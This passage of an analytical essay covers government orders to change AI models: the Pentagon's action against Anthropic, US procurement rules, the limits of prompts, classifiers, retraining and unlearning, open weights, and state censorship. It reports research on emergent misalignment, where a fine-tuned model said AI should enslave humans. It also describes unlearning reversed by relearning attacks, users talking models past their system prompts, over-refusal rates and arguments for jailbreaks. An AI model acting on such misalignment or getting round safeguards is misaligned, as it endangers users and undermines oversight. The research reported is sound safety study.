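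Katsas had more room than Lin because of the difference in wording, and he was reviewing a narrower measure. A boycott by every military contractor is much harder to explain as a contract dispute than the removal of one product from Pentagon systems. But the judgments do conflict on the exclusion itself, since Hegseth made one decision on one set of facts. Henderson's warning is the strongest objection to the majority's reading. Software licences commonly restrict what the buyer may do, and safeguards restrict what the model will do, so on that reading the Act could reach almost any AI supplier that keeps some limits.

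The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

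### Buying "unbiased" models

The government can also use its purchases to influence a model's answers. Under President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that a developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the Founding Fathers.

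The order puts pressure on vendors through their government contracts. If a vendor breaks the principles and fails to correct the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The order does not dictate what companies sell to anyone else, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

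The guidance that the White House budget office issued in December 2025 is milder than the order's title suggests. Under it, agencies mainly request documents from vendors, such as a usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask about system prompts and tests for bias, but the guidance discourages them from demanding the model's weights. A company can therefore probably comply by providing this information, without retraining its model.

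The second principle is harder to apply evenly. The only ideological dogma it names is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), so officials have much clearer grounds to object to a slant to the left than to one to the right. Unlike the Chinese standard, which has pass marks, neither the order nor the guidance sets a numerical test for neutrality. That leaves companies more freedom, but makes it harder for a vendor to show that its answers were neutral when an agency disagrees. A vendor that sells one model to everybody might adjust it for all customers, because that could cost less than maintaining a separate federal version.

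## Do ordered changes make a model safer?

The Pentagon wanted a model with fewer limits, but governments more often say the changes they order will make AI safer. Whether the changes succeed depends on what engineers can do to a finished model, and on whether anyone outside the company can tell if they worked.

### The case for ordering a change

Some harms appear only after a model reaches the public, as with GPT-4o's excessive flattery in April 2025. OpenAI said some expert testers had told it before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but that it released the update because people who tried it liked it. Safeguards also cost money to run and block requests that customers are paying to have answered. A company therefore has commercial reasons to leave a fault alone for a while.

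OpenAI nevertheless began restoring the earlier version three days after the update, without being ordered to. An order probably adds little when a fault embarrasses the company and annoys its customers, but it adds more when customers like the fault or when the victims are not customers, as with the people whose photographs Grok edited to make them appear undressed.

An order to the provider of a hosted model also protects every user at once, including people who never heard of the problem.

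### What engineers can change

The times in this table are rough estimates for a large hosted model. The last column assumes an outsider with an ordinary account and no access to the company's systems.

| Change | Time | Precision | Main side effect | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Hours | Low | The instruction affects unrelated answers | Sample answers, and the prompt itself if the company publishes it |
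| Add a classifier | Days to weeks | Poor when harmful requests are rare | Harmless requests blocked | Whether it stops known attacks; false alarms only roughly |
| Train the model further | Days to weeks | Good only with carefully matched examples | Other behaviour changes | Sample answers, on the target subject and on others |
| Unlearn particular data | Days to weeks | Low | Damage to related knowledge | Whether answers changed, but not whether the knowledge is gone |
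| Remove data and retrain | Months | Good for factual knowledge | Cost, and gaps in legitimate knowledge | Little without the training data |
| Limit by country or user | Hours for a country, weeks for identity checks | Low | Lawful users shut out | Whether a connection from that country works |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | None | Everyone loses every use | That the service is off, but not that the weights are gone |

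### Instructions and filters

A provider that wanted its chatbot to stop accusing the deputy mayor of bribery could add an instruction to the system prompt the same afternoon. This would not change the model's weights. The model processes the instruction along with the rest of the conversation, so a persistent user can often get the model to ignore it.

A line in a system prompt about one subject can also affect answers about others. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt. The company then started publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets anyone compare versions. When a provider keeps its prompt secret, outsiders can only try to infer changes from the model's answers.

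A classifier is harder to argue past, but it misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests, of which 10,000 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 9,900 harmful requests and about 1 million harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless. Catching more of the harmful requests would barely change this. For even half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier could flag only about one harmless request in 10,000.

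A million false alarms may be acceptable if the other 9,900 requests sought help with a biological weapon, but hardly if they sought rude jokes about a minister. A provider can make false alarms less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a slower second check or, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, to a less capable model. But an order that specifies only what the classifier must catch gives the provider no reason to do this. The Chinese standard is an exception because it caps refusals of legitimate questions at 5%.

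Outsiders can test a classifier with known attacks. But measuring a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of realistic innocent requests, and only the provider sees real ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says that even a good classifier will probably not stop every attack.

### What else does further training change?

Further training changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour does not depend on a separate filter. However, it is hard to make a model refuse one kind of request without making it refuse similar ones too.

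In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues tested a change that a regulator might well order. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. In one version, refusals of manipulative requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. A regulator who saw only those figures would miss that the model also refused 74% of a set of safe questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 2% before the training.

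The researchers then added pairs of requests on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. On a separate set of such pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Training can therefore make refusals more precise, at least in a small model, but someone has to write and check the paired examples. An order with a deadline of a few days makes it more likely that the developer will train without them.

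Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that the answers did not mention. The trained model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for. The researchers suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples as well as from their content.

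Since the researchers chose harmful examples on purpose, the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of an order to add a safeguard. It is more relevant to an order to remove one, but the evidence on removal is mixed. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not become generally malicious. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), however, training models to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity, could also reduce refusals in unrelated areas such as bias. A little extra training on examples from the affected areas largely restored the refusals. Engineers who had to remove one refusal from Claude could probably repair this kind of damage, but only in the areas they thought to test.

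Measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the AI model that grades the answers, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers also still disagree about why training on a narrow task affects a model's behavior more broadly. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about the sort of author it should imitate. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers found a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent such a character. When they blocked it throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero.

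Training on harmless data can weaken a model's existing safeguards. In the experiments for *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on ordinary instruction-following data reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests to between 60.5% and 65.5%. After any ordered retraining, the model should therefore be tested again on everything it refused before, including subjects the order didn't cover. Outsiders can do this only if they have a record of the old model's answers, because the provider usually replaces the old version.

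### Can a model forget?

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain training data. Retraining without the data would do this exactly, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large models. Engineers therefore try to approximate that result by adjusting the finished model. This could help the deputy mayor if the model had learned the bribery story from a false article, but if the model made the story up, there is no article to unlearn.

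Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods against four requirements. A method had to remove the chosen information, keep the model's other knowledge, leave no visible sign that something was missing, and let the provider show that the deletion had happened. The third requirement matters because a visible gap reveals that somebody asked for a deletion. No method met all four, and in the main comparison ten of the eleven failed to keep the model's other knowledge.

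The proof of deletion compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the same text. Only the provider has both models, so a regulator would have to trust the provider's calculation or get access to both. Tiwary and colleagues also propose a fix that improves the scores of almost every method. It uses the original model to draft each answer and rejects drafts containing information that should have been removed. The provider would have to keep running a model that still contains the data. That may be acceptable when the aim is to stop certain answers, but it is hard to reconcile with an order to delete the data.

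Methods with similar forgetting scores can also do different amounts of damage. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared how much twelve methods altered a model's handling of the target subject, neighbouring subjects and general text. When the target was hazardous biology and hacking knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one method affected the neighbouring material slightly more than the target (a shift of 6.62% against 6.43%). Three others changed almost nothing. A biology student might notice the difference between these methods, but a test limited to questions about weapons might not reveal it.

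Most methods also seem to hide knowledge more than they erase it. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, reports that a small amount of further training on related, harmless data can restore the supposedly forgotten material. Ataee and Triantafillou cite an experiment in which a single training step was enough. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the problem to unlearning mostly changing the parts of the model's internal activity that are easiest to restore. Its method changes the less prominent parts and resists such retraining better. Hiding knowledge may be enough in a hosted model, which users ordinarily cannot retrain, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model.

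### Training without the dangerous data

If a model was never trained on dangerous material, retraining can recover much less of it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. A keyword list picked out suspect documents, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which to discard. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on biothreat questions. They also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

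More precise filters may work even better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A model with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much computing to become as good at medicine as one trained on unfiltered data, and the effect was larger in larger models.

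These results come from models far smaller than ChatGPT's. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a web search. No defence they tried survived an attack that combined such information with hostile retraining. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Data removal would therefore suit an order about pathogens better than one about insults or political slant.

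Filtering the training data took less than 1% of the computing in O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, but retraining a large commercial model takes months. In practice, an order to remove data and retrain a model already in use would therefore affect the next model rather than the current one.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is an example of a more limited removal. Moonshot found that the model was getting better at hacking as a by-product of general training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that before the open release, Moonshot chose, without being ordered to, to remove security-related material from the two later stages of training while keeping ordinary coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to take control of the program within three attempts.

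Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The later training therefore added about 57 points, and the removal reduced the score by fewer than ten. Moonshot aimed only to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, and it reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored higher, at 85.7%. The removal probably did less than O'Brien and colleagues' filter because it left the earliest stage of training alone, and because breaking software uses many of the same skills as writing it. Outsiders can test the released model, but only Moonshot has the version needed to repeat the comparison.

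### Limits on access and withdrawal

Limiting who may use a model leaves the model unchanged. A provider can set up a geoblock within hours, though users can get around it with a VPN. Identity checks work better, but a company that lacks them, as Anthropic did in June 2026, cannot add them as quickly. An outsider can easily test a geoblock by trying to connect from a blocked region, but would struggle to tell how many people are evading it.

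Withdrawing a hosted model is quick and certain. How much this improves safety depends largely on whether rival models can do what the withdrawn model could, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5.

### What a car recall has that an AI order lacks

Carmakers now repair many faults by sending new software to cars on the road, which resembles an ordered change to a hosted model, but the law around the repair is different. In the United States, a carmaker must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, an appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, including foreseeable misuse by owners. The carmaker must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of finding a defect, repair the cars for free, and report every quarter on how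 many it has fixed. If the carmaker disputes the defect, NHTSA must hear its arguments before ordering a recall.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall followed an investigation of more than two years by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Tesla sent the repair as a software update over the air. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair worked, because updated cars were still crashing. It was also concerned that drivers could switch off part of the repair.

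AI law has no settled equivalent of "a significant number fail". No regulator has said how many harmful answers in a million make a chatbot defective, and the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 over one jailbreak report without publishing a test. The EU's nudification ban comes closest, because it considers whether the output is reproducible and whether the safeguards are state of the art. With a standard like that, a company would also know when it had done enough.

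Follow-up is easier than with cars in one way, because a repair to a hosted model reaches every user at once and nobody has to count how many units have been fixed. But a provider may replace the model within months, and the next version may bring the fault back, whereas a repaired car usually stays repaired. Somebody therefore has to keep testing, as reporters did with Grok after X's restrictions. Evidence is also scarcer, because a harmful conversation may leave only a log on the company's servers, while a car crash leaves a wreck and a police report.

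The Tesla investigation also shows that careful proof can take two years, which is longer than many AI models stay on the market. A regulator that worked at NHTSA's pace would often reach a finding about a model nobody uses any more.

### Once the weights are public

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face offers the weights for download and gives the commands for running them on one's own machines. There is no list of owners like the one a carmaker uses for a recall, and Moonshot has no connection to the downloaded copies through which it could send a fix.

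Every method in the table becomes weaker as a result. Even safeguards trained into the weights do not last. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier ones consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training. Data filtering holds up best, but the developer has to apply it before publication.

Safeguards may also be missing from the start. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* quotes the agencies' conclusion that, when directed and given network access, the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself. A later order to Moonshot would not change the copies of K3 that people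 already have.

Open models also limit what an order to a hosted model can achieve. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If open models stay about that far behind, an order that removes a dangerous ability from a hosted model would delay access to that ability only by months. The delay can still help, for instance by giving people time to repair software that the model can attack.

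### Keeping the ability to restrain AI

Some researchers argue that governments should preserve the power to restrain AI even if they see no reason to use it yet. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) describes how they could lose it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

He argues that a government has a much better chance of stopping a dangerous model before it is trained. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor because most are in a few large data centres. Running the finished model takes only a few chips.

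Even a company that deleted every copy of the model afterwards could not prove it to a rival government. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose control. Chips could spread to places nobody tracks, or a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model. Better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a limit on the size of training runs would soon let dangerous models through. Society could become so dependent on AI that restraint became politically impossible. Many of these changes are hard or nearly impossible to reverse, and Barnett thinks nobody can tell in advance which one will prove decisive. He therefore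 wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and building enough trust between the United States and China for each to inspect the other.

The weak point in Barnett's argument is its definition of the models that governments should prevent. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, or if somebody could modify it to help build another model that would. Read broadly, this definition might cover models already on sale. And if nobody can recognise the point of no return, the argument always supports acting now, whatever the evidence of danger.

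His proposals are more modest than his definition, since none requires a government to change or withdraw any model today. They support a power to stop training or publication more directly than a power to alter a hosted chatbot, because by his reasoning a change at that stage comes late. The harm they could do also depends on who holds the power. Barnett notes that a state needs largely the same systems to halt AI development as to steer it, and a government could steer it towards ends unrelated to preventing catastrophe.

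## How can these powers be used for censorship or favouritism?

Governments have so far issued few formal orders about AI models, so most evidence of abuse comes from their longer history of ordering platforms and search engines to remove material. India, Turkey and Russia all issue many such orders. Their laws cover real harms such as fraud, but officials have also used them against reporters and critics.

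### The figures for India, Turkey and Russia

Companies publish some of the figures, and monitoring groups count the rest. For India, *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (Fathima Zahra H) reports Meta's latest figures, and Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* reports Google's. The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* gives a count of government orders obtained by The Indian Express. The figures for Turkey come from the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), which tracks blocking, and appear in its *Conclusion and General Assessment* and bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026). Recent figures for Russia are more limited, and include a short table from Automattic, which owns Tumblr.

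| Country | Measure | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Facebook and Instagram items that Meta restricted | January–June 2026 | 5.44 million, up from 41,400 in the previous six months | Fathima Zahra H |
| India | Government orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube | March–July 2026 | Nearly 195,000 | The News Minute |
| India | Items that courts, police and agencies asked Google to remove | January–June 2026 | 65,091 | Free Press Journal |
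| Turkey | Blocked websites and domains | 2006–2025 | 1,505,484 | İFÖD |
| Turkey | News items blocked or removed on security grounds | 2025 | 2,118 | İFÖD |
| Turkey | X accounts under blocking orders | September–November 2026 | At least 4,947 | bianet |
| Russia | Removal requests to Google | January–June 2026 | More than from any other country | Free Press Journal |
| Russia | Agency requests to Automattic | January–June 2025 | 97 of 169 worldwide | Automattic |

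Several of these numbers overstate censorship. About 70% of the domains that Turkey's telecoms regulator blocked in 2025 were gambling sites, according to İFÖD. Meta says most of its Indian restrictions came from automated compliance rather than a matching rise in individual orders.

The Indian order count is also not directly comparable with the earlier figure newspapers use, 2,312 orders to 19 platforms between October 2024 and October 2025. That figure covers only the Sahyog portal, which X refused to join, and using it makes the rise look more than eightyfold. Thyagarajan's *Complied with 91% of 29,118 takedown requests* reports that X alone received 29,118 government requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 91% of them.

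The Russian numbers probably understate censorship, because Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X) in 2022 and has little reason to send requests to services its residents cannot openly reach. However, some requests are justified. Automattic removed content after 76% of Russia's requests because the content broke the company's own rules, and after only 5% solely because Russia asked.

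### Grounds that widen

Until October 2024, Turkish judges could block a news story for violating somebody's "personality rights". İFÖD identified 49,533 stories sanctioned in this way over about ten years. After the Constitutional Court annulled the provision, politicians, senior officials and companies close to the government turned to Article 8/A of the same law, which protects national security and public order, to suppress stories about alleged bribery and nepotism. Others asked civil courts for temporary injunctions, which some judges granted without hearing the publisher.

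A deputy mayor who had taken a bribe would find Article 8/A more useful than a law against false statements, because Article 8/A doesn't require anyone to show that the story is false. İFÖD campaigns against these laws and has sued over blocks, so its account of people's motives deserves some caution. Its counts are more reliable because they are based on specific decisions and web addresses.

On 30 September 2026 a judge in Istanbul blocked the X accounts of several journalists and of EngelliWeb, İFÖD's project for recording blocks. The stated reasons were again national security and public order, according to İFÖD's *EngelliWeb, basın kuruluşları ve gazetecilerin X hesaplarına erişim engeli* (2026). Similarly, in March 2022 Russian prosecutors had the broadcasters TV Rain and Echo of Moscow blocked, accusing them of spreading false information about the army.

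In India, more people can now give orders, and more may have to obey them. The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* reports that Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, received two notices that he says came from police inspectors, although the 2025 rules require a much more senior officer. One concerned a video of pilgrims blocking a highway, which police said promoted violence. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Proposed Indian IT Rules grant government powers to censor independent journalists* (2026) reports that the government has also proposed extending a code of ethics for broadcasters and large streaming platforms to individual creators.

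A short deadline does not by itself lead to mass removal. The EU gives platforms one hour to act on an order against terrorist content, a narrow category, yet X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists just three accounts and twelve posts removed after such orders in the year. This is one platform's record, but it suggests that how much content a law covers matters at least as much as how quickly platforms must act.

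### Why companies refuse more than they must

A company that fears a penalty may over-comply even if it does not share the government's aims. If it weighs only money, it will refuse a topic when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size exceeds what the company earns from answering.

In a hypothetical example, users ask a chatbot 100,000 questions a month about the deputy mayor, and the company earns $1,000 from the answers, at one cent each. About 100 of the answers would be unlawful. The company estimates a 1% chance each month of a $1 million fine, so its expected loss is $10,000 a month. Refusing every question about her would therefore save the company money, but it would also block about 99,900 lawful answers.

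Even with a filter, answering may lose money. If the filter cuts the chance of a fine to 0.1% but costs $500 a month, the company still expects to spend $1,500 on the filter and fines to earn $1,000. Without a filter, answering would be profitable only if the fine were below $100,000.

By the same calculation, the company would keep answering questions about popular subjects. If users asked 20 million questions a month about football, the company would earn $200,000 and accept the $10,000 risk. Over-compliance therefore falls hardest on subjects that matter a great deal to a few people, such as a corruption case in a small city, because the company earns one cent per answer however important the answer is.

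A vague law adds to the pressure to refuse because it raises the chance of a penalty even for lawful answers. Real companies also care about their reputations, and customers may leave a chatbot that refuses too much, so the pressure is weaker than the incentive model implies. But a fine for answering, with no penalty for refusing, still pushes companies toward refusal.

India's three-hour rule also puts platforms under time pressure. Meta connected its systems directly to the Sahyog portal, so content flagged there can be removed without separate human review. The rules also require platforms to block identical copies automatically. Some of the 5.44 million restrictions may therefore be legally required, but Meta has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell how many removed lawful posts.

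Google's figures suggest that review makes a difference. Google took no action on 19,402 of the 65,091 items that Indian authorities named, and said it had too little information to act on another 17,473. Google and Meta receive different requests, so Meta's removals would not necessarily fail a review at the same rate, but a system that complies automatically cannot identify any that would. A Turkish law that took effect on 1 November 2026 also leaves little time for review, giving the largest platforms one hour to carry out urgent orders under Article 8/A.

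### Pressure without an order

On 10 October 2026, police in Delhi detained people who had come to protest against India's chief election commissioner, and the IT ministry sent Meta an advisory about its recommendation algorithms. The advisory asked the company to avoid "disproportionate exposure" of users to a limited set of narratives, according to *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026). The next day, Instagram restricted access in India to a video with more than 11 million views that showed a woman clinging to a pole as police tried to detain her.

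The timing does not prove that the advisory caused the restriction, which could have followed an ordinary takedown notice. But the advisory shows how officials can ask for less coverage of a protest while appearing to ask for balance. A similar message might ask a chatbot company for "balanced" answers about the election commissioner without identifying a specific answer that anyone could defend.

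The closest parallel to an order changing a model is one that Vietnam gave Meta. In August 2026 the country's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to adjust the algorithms of its text-based social network, Threads, so that fewer people would see posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta risked losing access to the country if it refused. According to Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies*, the posts broke none of the company's rules, but Meta removed certain topics from the app's list of trending subjects in Vietnam to keep the service available. People could still find the posts by searching.

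This was a compromise, and Meta did more than most companies by disclosing it. The ministry still got part of what it wanted without having any posts deleted.

### Selective enforcement and secrecy

An official can also enforce a reasonable rule against opponents only. In July 2026 Instagram temporarily blocked access in India to the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical Indian protest movement with more than 24 million followers. Posts by opposition politicians disappeared too, and in February the news site The Wire briefly lost its Instagram account after publishing a cartoon about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to SFLC.in's *Censorship by Uncertainty*.

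Party bias does not explain every removal. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) describes prominent right-wing accounts that disappeared as well. Uneven enforcement can also come from carelessness. The Internet Governance Project (2026) tested six Indian internet providers that receive the same blocking orders and found 43,083 blocked domains. Only 1,414 of these were blocked by all six, though some of the gap may come from blocking methods that the test did not detect.

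Showing deliberate favouritism would require comparing similar posts about different politicians, and secrecy makes that difficult. India keeps orders under section 69A confidential. Meta tells most users worldwide which authority asked for a restriction, but it doesn't tell users in India, citing legal obligations and regulatory considerations. When Instagram restricted posts by Scroll and The Hindu about people injured by security forces' pellet guns in Kashmir, it told the outlets only that it was following India's IT rules. The Wire reports that Meta called some prominent removals operational errors. Without seeing the orders, outsiders cannot easily tell whether those removals were errors or favours to the government.

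The US government's secrecy leaves similar doubts about whether it singled out Anthropic in June 2026.

### Why abuse inside a model is harder to see

When a platform deletes a post, its author usually notices and may have a copy. Groups such as SFLC.in, which had recorded more than 200 removals linked to the Indian protests by mid-October, can add the removal to a public list. When a chatbot leaves information out of an answer, there is no author to complain, and the user who receives a short, polite reply about the deputy mayor doesn't know that last month's version would have mentioned the court case.

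An order may also make a chatbot mention something less often without removing it entirely. Suppose a chatbot mentions the case in 60% of its answers before an order and 50% after it. A reporter who asks 20 times before and 20 times after would expect about 12 mentions and then 10, a difference that chance often produces. With 400 questions each time, the expected fall from 240 to 200 would be hard to attribute to chance. But she would have had to ask the first 400 before the change, when she had no reason to suspect anything.

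Even a clear change in a model's behaviour has many possible causes. Companies update models and filters for their own reasons, and a new safety classifier can block political questions by accident. The audits of Chinese models described earlier found that they differed greatly from American ones, but could not determine how much of the difference came from government rules.

No leading developer seems to publish a regular count of government demands to change what its model says. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* does count government requests for information about users. In the first half of 2026, there were 620 requests that did not seek the content of conversations, 146 that did, and 28 emergency requests.

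Favouritism is in one way easier to investigate in a hosted model than in a platform's decisions to delete posts, because investigators can't rerun those decisions. Anyone can ask a hosted model the same question hundreds of times, changing only the politician's name.

### Is alignment research building a censor's toolkit?

Alignment research develops ways to make AI models behave as people intend, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the field is also unintentionally building tools for censorship and manipulation.

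The argument starts from the premise that alignment methods have no built-in purpose. A common definition of alignment refers to "human intentions and values" without specifying whose. The training methods that make a model withhold bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold a historical fact. The premise is correct but shows little by itself, because it is also true of many tools for moderating or ranking information.

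Ball and Hackemann go through the methods engineers use to shape a model, from filtering its training data to editing its system prompt, and argue that each could be used for censorship. Governments can force companies to use any of these methods, and developers can use them directly. To avoid calling every disputed rule misuse, Ball and Hackemann reserve the word for uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who have no way to see or challenge what is being done.

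Their evidence that misuse has already begun is strongest for China. They cite press reports that the internet regulator has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The published standard has only 500 prompts for refusal. Journalists also watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, replace a finished answer critical of President Xi Jinping with a refusal.

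The paper's main example of private misuse is Grok, whose behaviour shifted towards Elon Musk's political views after apparent changes to its system prompt. This supports the paper's point about motive, but it also shows how clumsy the method was. The changes that led Grok to praise Hitler included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

Finally, the stakes are rising. In a survey of six countries, weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, and finding information was the most common use. A few companies supply most of the leading models. Freedom House, which monitors civil liberties, has recorded fifteen straight years of declining internet freedom.

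Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They call for outside audits, tests of what models suppress and competition between models, and they want researchers to discuss more candidly how others might misuse their work.

The argument holds only if better alignment methods make censorship worse than it would otherwise be, which still has to be shown. Governments can already ban a foreign model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, and a keyword list needs no alignment research. More precise tools could also either reduce censorship or make it harder to notice. In the invented example above, a filter that cost $100 a month and reduced the chance of a fine to 0.01% would lower the expected loss to $200. The company would then keep answering questions about the deputy mayor, so the public would lose fewer lawful answers. But the same precision would help a censor. A crude filter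 that blocks every question about the president annoys millions of people and is easy to notice, while a precise one can hide a single scandal and leave the rest of the conversation normal.

Alignment methods also prevent harm, such as models helping criminals or giving dangerous replies to suicidal users. Ball and Hackemann argue that the research should continue for this reason. That is an argument against abandoning the methods, but it doesn't help in deciding which orders to accept.

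A harder objection is that developers shape answers whether or not a government asks. They choose the training data, the examples of good replies and the rules about sensitive subjects. Even without these choices, a model would reproduce the biases of its training text, so there is no neutral version for a government order to alter. Ball and Hackemann partly anticipate this by listing developers among the possible abusers. But the objection weakens any proposal that relies only on keeping governments out, because users would then depend on a company's choices instead. The main difference is that a government order can bind every company at once, whereas a user who dislikes one company's answers can try another's.

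One libertarian view treats jailbreaks as insurance against censorship, much like VPNs. The comparison has some force, since a safeguard that nobody can bypass can also enforce a government's ban on certain subjects. But a jailbreak that bypasses every safeguard gives access to weapons instructions as well as banned history, so the case for tolerating jailbreaks is much weaker for models with dangerous abilities.

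### Can one country's order reach everyone?

A government with a large market can influence products used in other countries. Ball and Hackemann suggest that developers might apply the strictest country's rules to all users because training a separate version for each country is expensive.

Platforms have mostly restricted content only in the country whose law requires it. Meta says this is its practice, and geoblocking is easy. There are exceptions. The Wire listed 21 of its posts that platforms had withheld in India, and one more that people abroad could not open either, for reasons it could not establish.

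Developers can also vary a hosted chatbot's system prompts and filters by country. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed out of the Chinese market instead of training their models to follow its rules. The worry that one government's demands will affect users elsewhere is more serious when refusals are trained into the weights, especially if the developer publishes the weights. It is also more serious when countries' rules differ only slightly, because one cautious worldwide version may cost less than a version tailored to each country. Nobody seems to have shown that a developer changed a model worldwide to satisfy one government's political demand, though an outsider could easily mistake such a change for company policy.

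### Capture by companies and by officials

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and have it designed for their benefit. If a rule earns five companies $100 million each and costs 100 million users $5 each, the companies will hire lobbyists and the users will probably never hear of the rule. Regulators also depend on companies for technical knowledge and future staff.

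Powers over AI models can favour some companies over others. A company can write a standard around its own methods, or report a rival's fault. Testing requirements can protect large companies. If every update needs a $2 million test, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with $5 million may close.

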